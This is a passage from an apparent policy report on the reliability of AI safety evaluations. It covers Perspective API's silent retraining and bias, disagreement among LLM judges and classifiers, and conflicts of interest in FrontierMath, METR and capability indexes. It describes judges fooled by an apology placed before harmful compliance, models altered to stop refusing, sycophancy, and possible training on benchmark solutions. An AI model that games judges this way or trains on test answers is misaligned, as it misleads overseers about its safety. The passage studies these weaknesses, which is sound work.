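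Researchers also used different score thresholds. Nogara and colleagues put the usual range at 0.5 to 0.7, with 0.7 as Jigsaw's recommendation, and mention a study of ethnic insults on YouTube that used 0.9 on the identity-attack score. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), which covers about 20 million posts in Hindi, counts anything above 0.2 as toxic. That threshold may be reasonable, since the study checked it against other ways of detecting harmful content and a model can easily score one language lower than another. But readers can't compare the share of toxic posts in studies that used different thresholds, and many papers did not report theirs.

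Perspective also scores text without its context, so a sentence gets the same score whether the writer means it as an attack or quotes it to condemn it. According to a 2023 study that the review cites, the service scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit that the documentation did not mention. This hardly affects tweets, but a chatbot's answer can run to several thousand characters, and any abuse after the first 501 would not have affected the score.

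### Silent retraining

Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, with good reason, since slurs and coded language change. But it did not number the versions or let users call an older one. It had a mailing group for announcements, but said there that it could not notify users of every update. Such silent retraining leaves people who rely on a tool with no reliable way to know when the model behind it has changed.

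In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues sent the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, unchanged, through Perspective again and compared the new scores with those published in 2020 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The number of prompts scoring above 0.5, the threshold for toxic, had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts had moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had moved the other way. The paper gives the net fall as 49%, a figure that Hartmann and colleagues repeat, but its counts give 46% (a drop of 10,068 from 21,744). The full sentences from which the prompts came had also shifted down the scale. *RealToxicityPrompts* had drawn 25,000 of them from each quarter of the scale, but by 2023 the lowest quarter held 48,600 and the highest only 5,228.

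Many of the largest score changes look like corrections. In 2020, Perspective gave 0.87 to a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, and 0.78 to the words "Are you developing an IoT product". In 2023, they scored 0.01 and 0.02. Several obscene compound words that had scored below 0.3 rose above 0.5. The newer model was probably better, but papers and leaderboards that mixed its scores with the old model's caused problems.

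HELM, one of them, scored each model's output when it added the model and then kept the result. In April 2023, less than six months after HELM became public, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models. HELM's main toxicity measure, the share of outputs that count as toxic, changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 0.107 to 0.090 and climbed from 35th place to 23rd. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 kept its score of 0.101 but dropped three places because other models had moved ahead of it.

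The changes were small in absolute terms, and the least toxic models barely moved, so someone who wanted one of the safest models would have chosen much the same ones before or after the rescoring. But a comparison of two mid-table models could easily have been wrong. The researchers worked at Cohere and its research lab, and Cohere's models held the top places before and after the rescoring. This is a reason to check the work, which others can do because the code, data and HELM's outputs are public.

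Research on making models less toxic had a related problem, which favored new methods. Teams would score their new method with the current version of Perspective but copy rivals' scores from older papers. Newer versions generally gave lower scores, so the new method looked less toxic relative to its rivals than it was. One method, UDDIA, had an average worst-case toxicity of 33.2% in its paper, but 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text a few months later. They found no announcement that would explain the drop. When they also rescored the competing methods, UDDIA compared less well with them than it had in the original paper.

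One proposed safeguard for leaderboards takes little work. The organisers keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the scores have changed, the tool has changed, and the organisers must rescore everything. A regulator could require the same check of a verifier that rents its scoring tool, even if the tool's owner refused to number its versions. The check would not reveal what had changed or whether the new version was better, and it works only while the service is running.

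### Errors that outsiders could measure but not explain

Perspective's mistakes fell more heavily on some groups than on others. Jigsaw's own researchers published an early finding that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) then found high scores for ordinary phrases in African-American English. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) examined words from India and six other countries, and Nogara and colleagues studied German. The table gives some of these studies' comparisons.

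| Text | Score | Comparison | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I saw his ass yesterday." | 0.95 | "I saw him yesterday." | 0.06 | Sap and colleagues |
| "You are a Tamilian!" | 0.74 | "You are a Californian!" | 0.17 | Ghosh and colleagues |
| English sentence with a Hindi obscenity | 0.10 | Same sentence with the English equivalent | 0.97 | Ghosh and colleagues |
| German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines (median) | 0.132 | Same tweets in English translation (median) | 0.012 | Nogara and colleagues |

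The single sentences show that the errors existed, but not how common they were. Sap and colleagues give some idea in an appendix. In two collections of tweets that other researchers had gathered to study abusive language, toxicity scores rose with the likelihood that a tweet was in African-American English, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.45. Among random tweets the correlation was only 0.06, and it was 0.04 when they used users' self-reported race. The bias in everyday text therefore seems much weaker than the example suggests, although a weak correlation across all tweets could still hide a large gap among the few that score above a threshold.

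The same study offers a plausible cause. Crowdworkers rated tweets on a scale from 0 (not offensive) to 1 (offensive). Workers who were told that a tweet was probably in African-American English gave such tweets an average of 0.44 for whether they could offend anyone, while workers who were not told gave them 0.55. Annotators who don't recognise a dialect may therefore label harmless text as toxic, and a model trained on their labels will do the same. But Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were, so outsiders could not establish whether unfamiliar dialect, the labelling instructions or the choice of comments had caused the problem in Perspective.

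Ghosh and colleagues faced a similar obstacle. They reported having no access to Perspective's training data, although two of the four gave Google Research as their affiliation. They collected 73 million tweets from seven countries and picked out words that were unusually common in one country's high-scoring tweets. They then put the words into 33 template sentences to see how each one changed the score. Words such as "muslim" and "feminist" raised it, while some local insults had little effect. Raters in most of the countries broadly agreed that these were errors, though Nigerian raters agreed less.

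The researchers trained a substitute model on comments Jigsaw had made public and tried some simple repairs, such as deleting every training comment that contained one of the problem words. None of the repairs reduced the bias much, and the researchers suspect the substitute had inherited it from the general-purpose language model it was built on. So access to the training data would have helped outsiders diagnose Perspective's faults but might not have been enough to fix them.

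The German study went furthest in looking for a cause. Tweets from German-speaking countries had a median score of 0.075, against 0.023 for tweets from other European countries. To test whether German speakers were simply ruder, Nogara and colleagues machine-translated German tweets into English and scored both versions. At the 0.7 threshold, a platform would have removed about ten times more tweets in German than in English translation. To check whether translation had softened the insults, they did the same with Italian tweets, whose scores hardly changed, and also translated Italian tweets into German, with similar results. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English ones.

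A few values, repeated exactly to eight decimal places, made up more than 10% of the German scores, whereas scores in other languages were spread smoothly. Nogara and colleagues ruled out letters such as ä and ö as the cause, because German tweets without them showed the same pattern and Swedish tweets, which also use those letters, did not. Particular words did not explain it either. The pattern looks more like a technical fault than annotator prejudice, but finding the fault would have required access to the model. The researchers scored their first tweets in September 2022 and the rest in late 2023, so the problem lasted at least a year. Earlier studies had reported that German messages were more toxic than English ones, for example in Telegram groups about the QAnon conspiracy theory, and the fault may account for part of that difference.

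Like these researchers, a regulator that received only scores could have noticed that German scores were different, if it had thought to check, but it could not have told the owner what to fix.

### When one tool labels, filters and grades

Researchers used Perspective's scores to label new toxicity datasets. Developers used it to remove toxic text from training data, as Google and DeepMind report doing, and evaluators then used it to grade the finished models. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this repeated use amplified Perspective's errors. Using the same tool at every stage of building a model makes it less likely that a different tool or a human reader will catch a biased score.

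Suppose a training set contains 1,000 harmless sentences in African-American English, and Perspective wrongly marks 400 of them as toxic. The developer deletes those 400, so the model is trained on less of the dialect and writes it less often. An evaluator then grades the model with Perspective. The model scores better than a rival trained on all 1,000 sentences because it produces fewer sentences of the kind that Perspective wrongly flags. The original mistake now looks like an improvement in safety, and more testing with Perspective would give the same result.

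The same can happen with a new toxicity classifier. If its makers train and test it on Perspective's labels, it scores higher for copying Perspective's errors than for correcting them.

The logic is sound, but there is little evidence for the size of the effect. As evidence that filtering does harm, Hartmann and colleagues cite *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021). That study applied four methods of reducing toxicity to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and measured the model's perplexity, which is higher when a model finds a text harder to predict. With one method, perplexity roughly doubled on harmless tweets in mainstream English and more than quadrupled on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Before another method was applied, perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on mainstream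 English. At that method's strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

Xu and colleagues found these large effects after adjusting a finished model with human labels from one of Jigsaw's public datasets, not after filtering a training set with Perspective. Filtering with Perspective would probably do similar damage, but their result does not show how much. They also used Perspective to decide which of their test tweets were harmless, which illustrates how hard the tool was to avoid.

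It is also not known how often the full loop occurred. The review puts each paper in a single category, so its counts can't show how many models went through both a Perspective filter and a Perspective test. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their case for a self-reinforcing loop rests on qualitative evidence, and they leave measuring the loop to others.

Google could also use Perspective to grade its own models. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on one of Google's language models, reports the model's toxicity as measured by Perspective on *RealToxicityPrompts*. There is no sign that Google adjusted the classifier to favour its own models, and the paper openly reports that even mild prompts were very likely to produce some toxic continuation. But because Jigsaw could change the classifier without telling anyone, outsiders would have struggled to rule out such an adjustment. An evaluator can avoid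 this circularity fairly cheaply by grading with a tool that played no part in the training, or by having people read a sample of the outputs.

### The closure and the archive

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI, which have reduced demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and to Jigsaw's wish to work on other problems. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Users had at least ten months' warning, which is decent notice for a free product. Losing the tool as a scientific standard is more serious, because nobody outside Google has a copy of the model.

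From January 2027, nobody outside Google will be able to run a new language model through the old toxicity tests and get a comparable score. Researchers could score both old and new models' outputs with a different tool, but only where the original researchers kept and published the old outputs. Many disputed findings will also remain unresolved, because if two papers disagree and one may have used a faulty version of Perspective, nobody will be able to rescore the texts with Perspective to check.

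To limit the damage, Hartmann and colleagues scored 77 public datasets between 22 May and 28 August 2026 and released the results. The archive has 5,897,618 successful scores out of about 6.2 million attempts. Most failures were in languages that Perspective doesn't support. The archive includes *RealToxicityPrompts*, for which researchers now have scores from 2020, 2023 and 2026. For each text, it lists an identifier, the six scores and the time of the request. It leaves out the texts themselves, partly because of licences and privacy, so users must fetch them from the original datasets. Some old social media posts may have disappeared.

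Developers of a new classifier can run it on the archived texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's, but the archive cannot supply Perspective scores for new texts. The archived scores may also come from more than one version of the tool, since Jigsaw could have retrained the model during those three months. Perspective supplies no version number, so the time stamps are the best available substitute. Hartmann and colleagues set out ten requirements for a successor and ask Jigsaw to release the models for each language and the annotation guidelines, which would preserve far more than the scores do.

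### An open tool by commercial standards

Perspective may make private tools look better than they are, because Jigsaw published so much about it. Jigsaw's *Research* page lists public datasets, academic papers, open-source code and a public competition based on about two million comments. Jigsaw also released model cards (short descriptions of a model's uses and limits) and evidence of its own model's bias. Much of the criticism was possible only because of this material, and Hartmann and colleagues warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than tools that nobody can examine. At least one of its faults is common among commercial services. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five such services and found that they often relied on words for group identity, such as "black", to predict hate speech.

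Perspective was also better than most of the open alternatives at the time. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers on 240,000 tweets, labelled by people and drawn at random from a single day in eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average, only 0.7% were hateful. Each classifier was scored on how well it ranked the hateful tweets above the rest, with 100% for a perfect ranking and about 0.7% for a random one. Perspective's identity-attack score beat the best open hate-speech classifiers in every language except German, where the two were almost level. On Indian tweets it scored 43%, against 8% for the best open classifier, but on Nigerian tweets it scored 9%, against 31%.

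Even so, Perspective scored only 10% on English tweets, which is too low for removing posts without human review. Tonneau and colleagues compared it with open classifiers and two small language models available in 2024, so their results don't show how it would compare with today's models. The results suggest that researchers who kept using Perspective despite its known faults often chose sensibly. An open tool with version numbers would have given them more stable results, but probably less accurate ones in most languages.

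The case is a weaker guide to what would happen if a tool had legal force. Researchers used Perspective as a standard, and publishers used it for convenience. A wrong score moved a language model down a few places in a ranking, so its developer had little reason to spend money contesting it. A developer whose model failed a licensed verifier's test would have a strong reason to look for faults in the scorer, and might find them faster than academics found Perspective's. But it would look only for mistakes that made its model seem dangerous, because it would have no reason to look for those that made the model seem safe.

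## Experiments that swap the scoring tool and keep the answers

Perspective's scores for the same text changed over the years, but that evidence covers only one tool. To measure how much different tools disagree, researchers can save a model's answers and score them with each tool. The answers stay the same, so any difference in the results comes from the tools.

### Five scorers, one set of answers

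Khan and Hadfield-Menell ran this experiment on the five safety benchmarks whose criteria they compared. They collected answers from 13 open models: four ordinary chat models, three models altered to stop them refusing requests, and six popular fine-tunes (models trained further, for example on finance or medicine). Each model answered each question once, and all five scorers judged that answer. Pairing the five question sets with the five scorers gives 25 combinations, only five of which are the benchmarks as released.

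The effect is clearest in the answers to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts. The benchmark's own scorer marked 97.4% of these answers as unsafe, while every other scorer marked fewer than half.

| Scorer | Judging model | What it looks for | Unsafe rate on the same answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Some level of answer | 0.974 |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | Non-refusal, specificity and convincingness | about 0.45 |
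| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | An ethical concern | about 0.35 |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | Compliance that breaks policy, rated 4 or 5 out of 5 | about 0.29 |
| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B | Specific harmful details | about 0.12 |

Without the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, the rates still range from 12% to 45%. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left that scorer out when they compared models because it runs on a small, old model and gives rates close to 100% on the other question sets too. Three of the four remaining scorers use the same judging model, GPT-4o-mini, so the gap between 29% and 45% must come mainly from their instructions, scales and thresholds. If a regulator approved only GPT-4o-mini as a judge, the result would still depend heavily on those other choices.

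None of the scorers is necessarily wrong. The experiment had no human verdicts to check them against, and a tool that looks for any ethical concern ought to flag more answers than one that looks for specific harmful details. But an "unsafe rate" in a rule or a press release is ambiguous unless it is defined there. If a rule capped the rate at 30%, the average model in this experiment would pass with the JailbreakBench or HEx-PHI scorer and fail with the other three.

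Khan and Hadfield-Menell also tested whether the unsafe rate varies more with the scorer or with the questions. The rate's median standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 0.155 when they changed scorers and kept the questions fixed, and 0.099 when they changed the questions and kept the scorer fixed.

The evidence that scorers matter more is modest. They mattered more for 8 of the 13 models, and the p-value was 0.05, the usual cutoff for statistical significance. The gap was also narrower for the ordinary chat models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. The order matters less to a regulator than the size of the two effects, since either could move a model across a limit. The experiment also compares scorers only as wholes, so it can't show how much of the spread comes from the judging model, the instructions, the worked examples or the threshold.

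Scorers seem to disagree less when the questions are better. They disagreed most about answers to HarmEval's questions, with an average standard deviation of 0.197. HarmEval used Perspective to select highly toxic prompts, which favours crude wording over requests that have a clearly harmful answer. The average standard deviation was about 0.11 for questions from StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, which chose them partly because a model could answer them specifically. JailbreakBench's scorer varied least from one question set to another, though a scorer that gives low rates everywhere has less room to vary.

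### Which models and which harms

The choice of benchmark made little difference to the models at either end of the ranking. Google's Gemma 2 was among the three safest in every combination, and two of the models altered to stop refusing were always among the four least safe. The models in the middle moved much more. One finance model's rank varied across nine places out of 13, and another finance model and a medical one each varied across six. This is a problem for regulation because regulators need precise tests mainly for borderline models, where the results of these tests agree least.

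Agreement also depended on the kind of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell checked convergent and discriminant validity for each kind. For example, two benchmarks' privacy rankings should agree with each other more than either agrees with its own benchmark's rankings for other harms. The table gives both correlations, where 1 means an identical order.

| Harm category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
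|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Fraud passed the check. Adult content, physical harm and economic harm also passed, but each by less than 0.01. In the last three rows of the table, a model's rank depended more on whose benchmark the evaluator used than on the harm named in the label. Some of this may be because the researchers matched categories by name, and two privacy sections can contain quite different questions. The scorers disagreed mostly on borderline answers. When a model explained how data breaches expose private information, for example, some scorers penalised the explanation, while others rated an answer unsafe only if it included usable steps.

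### The format of the test

All 13 models in that experiment were open, and most were small. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and scored 60,112 answers in its main study. In a smaller experiment, five of the models answered the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended formats. On the three safety benchmarks in that experiment, scores were about 5 to 20 percentage points higher in the open-ended format.

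The largest gap was on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In multiple-choice form, GPT-5.2 resisted it in 57% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 42%. The ranking reversed in open-ended form, where Opus resisted it in 75% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 60%. This is weaker evidence about scorers than the crossed experiment, because the models wrote new answers for each format. Gringras also scored the multiple-choice answers with a key and the open-ended ones with an LLM judge, so the gap reflects the combined effect of the question format and the scoring method.

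The software around a model can change its score in the same way. One set-up split each question into smaller tasks for separate calls to the model, and measured safety fell by 7.3 points on average. But the software usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it split the question. When Gringras put the options back on a sample of questions, four of five models recovered 40% to 91% of the points they had lost. A good part of the apparent loss of safety therefore probably came from how the software presented the questions to the model.

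Gringras also found that scoring the same answers with a simple keyword-based refusal detector instead of the LLM judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings. At one stage, a bug in the code that extracted answers produced a false gap of 48 points on a test of factual recall. He found the bug by reading the raw answers next to their scores.

Gringras also estimated how reliable a single safety score would be if it combined his four main benchmarks. The estimate was 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. This result is a good reason not to base a release decision on such a score, but the interval is too wide to show that the score is worthless. The study also calls for caution because Opus 4.6 built most of the test software and was one of the models tested, though the finding about split questions held up when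 Gringras removed Opus from the analysis.

### What sways an LLM judge

Most AI benchmarks are scored without an LLM judge. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81% scored at least some answers by exact match with a key, while only 17% used an LLM judge. The review stops at 2024, though, and tests built on harmful requests depend on judges far more.

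Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested whether 11 judges from 2024 were sensitive to details irrelevant to safety. They paired each answer with a copy that opened with an apology and asked the judge which was safer. In one example, a model apologises, states that it cannot respond, and then writes the requested tweets promoting the chemtrail conspiracy theory. The two versions are equally harmful, so the right verdict is a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version almost every time, with a net preference of 97%. Most of the other judges also preferred it, but Command R had a net preference of 49% for the version without the apology.

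The effect was much smaller in a more realistic test. When the judges compared answers from two different models and one model's answers all began with an apology, its win rate moved by at most 15 points. Swapping the order of the answers moved it by up to 29. These are old judges, and newer ones may be harder to fool. Both researchers work at Cohere, and Cohere's Command R Plus came out as the most robust judge, so an independent replication would be useful. The judges that agreed best with human raters were not always the hardest to sway, so anyone who approves judges cannot rely on a good agreement figure to rule out this weakness.

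A regulator that writes its own definition of harm into a judge's instructions may change few of the judge's verdicts. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested altered definitions on 13 judges, three of them built specifically for safety. One definition counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even in a neutral request for information. On a set of prompts in four languages, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed about 5%. They also did about as well with no definition as with the researchers' standard one, which suggests that they were mostly applying what they had learned in training.

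The judges understood the task well enough. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the labels 1 and 2 and kept the same rules, the judges adapted more than twice as well. Most of them could also apply an absurd rule that only ball sports were unsafe. Alloula and colleagues conclude that people who mean to apply their own safety policy may end up applying a leading AI company's instead. If so, the score might reflect the policy of whichever company trained the judge, even if a legislature defined harm carefully and a verifier copied that definition into the judge's instructions.

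### Judges and classifiers that disagree

Different judges often reach different verdicts even with identical instructions. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges the same answers from one model. On English questions about violence and similar harms, the judges agreed 92% of the time about whether an answer was safe, compared with 74% on financial advice, automated decisions and similar matters.

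The second figure overstates how well the judges agree, because some agreement happens by chance. Two judges that each call 90% of answers safe at random will agree 82% of the time. The researchers therefore used a measure on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It came to 0.60 for violence and -0.04 for advice. Much of the disagreement about advice seems to come from one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of the answers unsafe because an AI system should not give such advice. That policy is defensible, but a developer would get a very different report from this judge than from the other five.

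The small classifiers that companies use to block harmful requests also give different results. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested three on medical queries. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of the harmful queries, while OpenAI's moderation service blocked 46%. Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of the harmless clinical questions, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma and almost none for OpenAI's service. An evaluator using these classifiers to count harmful queries would find more than twice as many with Llama Guard as with OpenAI's service.

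Sometimes a judging model returns no verdict. In an early trial for *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety project for African languages, up to 70% of judgements on unsafe prompts in those languages failed or were blocked, apparently because the judging models' own safety training interfered. An evaluator then has to drop the missing cases or count them as either safe or unsafe, and with so many missing, that choice could decide the result.

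Human labels could show which judge is right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with people's labels for 6,642 answers to adversarial prompts and found that the judges did little better than chance, though the sample included only answers that another automated judge had already flagged.

### Do judges favour their own developer's models?

A judge that favours related models would be a more serious problem than an erratic one, because its errors would help a particular company. This bias is hard to test for, because a model that prefers its own answers may be right. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank seven other models gave the same answer. Eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family answered 620 questions from practising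 doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written which. If a model puts its own answer second and the others put it fourth on average, the bias is two places.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias was largest for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at almost three places, and smallest for one of the Qwen models, at about a third of a place. Claude Opus 5 preferred its own answer in 99.4% of comparisons, but the other judges also tended to rank it first, and its bias was 0.97 places, below the average. Hiding the models' names did not reduce the bias, which was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. The judges were probably responding to style or reasoning habits that they shared with the answers.

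Judges also favoured the answers of their developer's two models taken together, but that figure includes each model's verdict on itself. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) avoided this overlap by not showing any judge its own answers. Across four families of open models, an answer got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. Text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%. Replacing a balanced panel of judges with other mixes changed 18.5% of the outcomes.

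Neither study used safety tests, and the evidence from safety tests suggests that judges don't favour models from their own family. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of judges scoring their own family more leniently. *MHSafeEval* (2026), which covers mental-health counselling, found none either, but it measured only how often two judges agreed, which is a weak test for favouritism. They agreed on whether a reply was harmful only 41% to 62% of the time, depending on the model that wrote it. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges with human raters and found no family effect in any of three families.

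Family bias in safety scoring is therefore plausible but unproven. It may be weaker than in tests where a judge picks the best answer, because safety judges usually rate one answer at a time against a rule. *EvalSafetyGap* still describes it as a conflict of interest for a model to grade safety-filtered versions of itself or a close relative. A judge from another developer would avoid the problem, as it would when Google uses Perspective on its own models.

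### What follows for regulation

Whoever chooses the scorer can change the result without changing the model, in some of these experiments by tens of percentage points. None of the studies shows a developer doing this on purpose. But a duty to evaluate, such as the one in Article 55 of the EU AI Act, doesn't prevent it if the developer can pick a scorer after seeing each one's results. Khan and Hadfield-Menell suggest that developers specify their tests in advance and report the full scoring set-up, including the judge's version, instructions and threshold, along with the other scorers they considered. The EU's AI Office can already rescore samples of answers from developers that sign its code of practice, and other regulators could require developers to save theirs. Rescoring is inexpensive because the model doesn't have to be run again. Using a panel of judges also helps, but Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant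 found that even their best panels remained sensitive to apologies and similar details.

These experiments provide less evidence about the tests that matter most under the FRONTIER Act, because none of them focuses on dangerous capabilities such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. Checking whether a model broke into a computer requires little judgment, so the choice of scorer may matter less. Rating how much an answer would help someone build a weapon is closer to the ambiguous cases on which the five scorers disagreed.

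Comparisons between tools are rare even when the tools are open. Bean and colleagues found that only 35% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with a comparison to another benchmark that measures something similar. Khan and Hadfield-Menell could compare five benchmarks because the makers of all five had published their questions and scoring instructions. The tools did not have to be fully open. GPT-4o-mini is proprietary, but anyone can pay to send it a text and see the verdict. The experiment becomes impossible when outsiders can't run a scorer on answers they choose, which could easily be the case with a verifier's in-house tool. Such a tool may be better or worse than the five in this experiment, and the lack of published faults is not evidence either way.

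A licensing authority could test closed scorers without making their owners reveal how the scorers work. It would give every scorer the same saved answers, as Connecticut could in its pilot. The results would show how far the scorers disagree and, if experts had already labelled several hundred of the answers, which scorers make mistakes.

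## Who owns, pays for and can see the tests used on frontier models

Outsiders can't yet run that kind of comparison on most of the tests developers cite for their strongest models, because the questions, the models or both are secret. But they can often find out who controls a test from disclosures, contracts and evaluators' statements.

A conflict of interest is easier to prove than a distorted result. A funding agreement is enough to show that a developer paid for a test of its own model. To show that the payment changed the score, someone has to find out what the score would have been without it, for instance by testing the model on questions the developer never saw. Several of the most influential measures have documented conflicts of interest, but proof that a result was distorted is much rarer.

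### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Many of the problems would take a specialist hours or days. At the time, the best models solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%. Epoch first mentioned OpenAI's support that day, when it thanked the company in a new version of its paper. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems said they had not known about the support.

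Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied in January 2025 that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and he thought it should have pushed harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had most of the problems and their solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch later said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to about 50 of them.

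In April 2025, Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got about 10%, well below the earlier 25%. Epoch pointed to innocent explanations for the gap. OpenAI may have given the model more computing power or a better set-up, the two tests used different selections of problems, and the released o3 differed from the December model. The lower score therefore doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, but outsiders had no way to check the original score, which is a serious weakness.

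Better evidence came from Tier 4, a harder set that Epoch added in 2025. OpenAI had the solutions to 28 of its 48 problems, and Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20. If OpenAI had trained on the solutions it had, the model should have solved a larger share of the 28. The result is therefore evidence that OpenAI did not cheat on Tier 4, although the held-out problems may have been easier and the result doesn't bear on the 2024 score. OpenAI could still have gained in subtler ways that its rivals could not, since a developer that knows what the problems look like can choose its training data accordingly.

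### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, owns the best-known measure of how long a task an AI agent can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mainly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success changes with the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model that nearly always succeeds at half-hour tasks and nearly always fails at eight-hour ones might have a horizon of two hours. OpenAI lists this measure among the independent evaluations of GPT-5 in its account of outside testing.

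METR relies on donations but acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it free access to their models. It keeps most of its tasks private so that developers can't train on them. Outsiders therefore have to trust that the tasks are fair and that METR's estimates of how long they take people are about right.

A more pressing problem in 2026 is that the tasks are too easy. The method needs some tasks at which the model usually fails, because otherwise the curve never falls to 50%. An update in January 2026 raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A month later, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours, and warned that the model had nearly exhausted the task set. This test could not have shown whether the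 model would be above or below a legal threshold of 40 hours.

Longer tasks help only for a while, and they are expensive because METR has to pay people to do them. In a 2026 note on alternative measures, METR says some comparisons with people stop working once an agent does at least as well as a person at every level of spending. It cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that models with no limit on how much text they could produce succeeded so often that no time horizon could be calculated. Errors in a test can also limit scores. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a once-standard exam for language models, contain mistakes, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating.

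### One index, two versions

The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to get around these ceilings by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, set out the method, using about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. They assume that each model has a single capability number and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. In its simplest form, the expected score is

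1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Models two, four and six units more capable score 88%, 98% and 99.8%. The benchmark barely separates the last two, but a harder one can, and results from models tested on both benchmarks can be used to put them on a single scale. Ho and colleagues concede that a single number oversimplifies what models can do and that the index shares the faults of the benchmarks it uses, including the risk that developers tune their models to those benchmarks.

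Google DeepMind funded this work and its researchers co-wrote it, although the index ranks Google's models against those of its rivals. The paper discloses this conflict of interest. Epoch runs a public implementation, so a sceptic can check for favouritism fairly easily by leaving out a benchmark, rerunning the calculation and seeing whether Google's models drop.

Anthropic adapted the code for Epoch AI's public index and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal data to the public data, so scores on Anthropic's version, the AECI, are not comparable with scores on Epoch's. The two indexes have similar names and use the same formula, but outsiders can recalculate only Epoch's.

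### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes determine each model's rating, which is similar to a chess rating. The site began as a university project at Berkeley, and its operator, LMArena, became a company in 2025, raised $100 million and started selling evaluations to developers. The site measures which answers people prefer, not whether models are safe, but it is the subject of the most detailed dispute so far about privileged access to a test.

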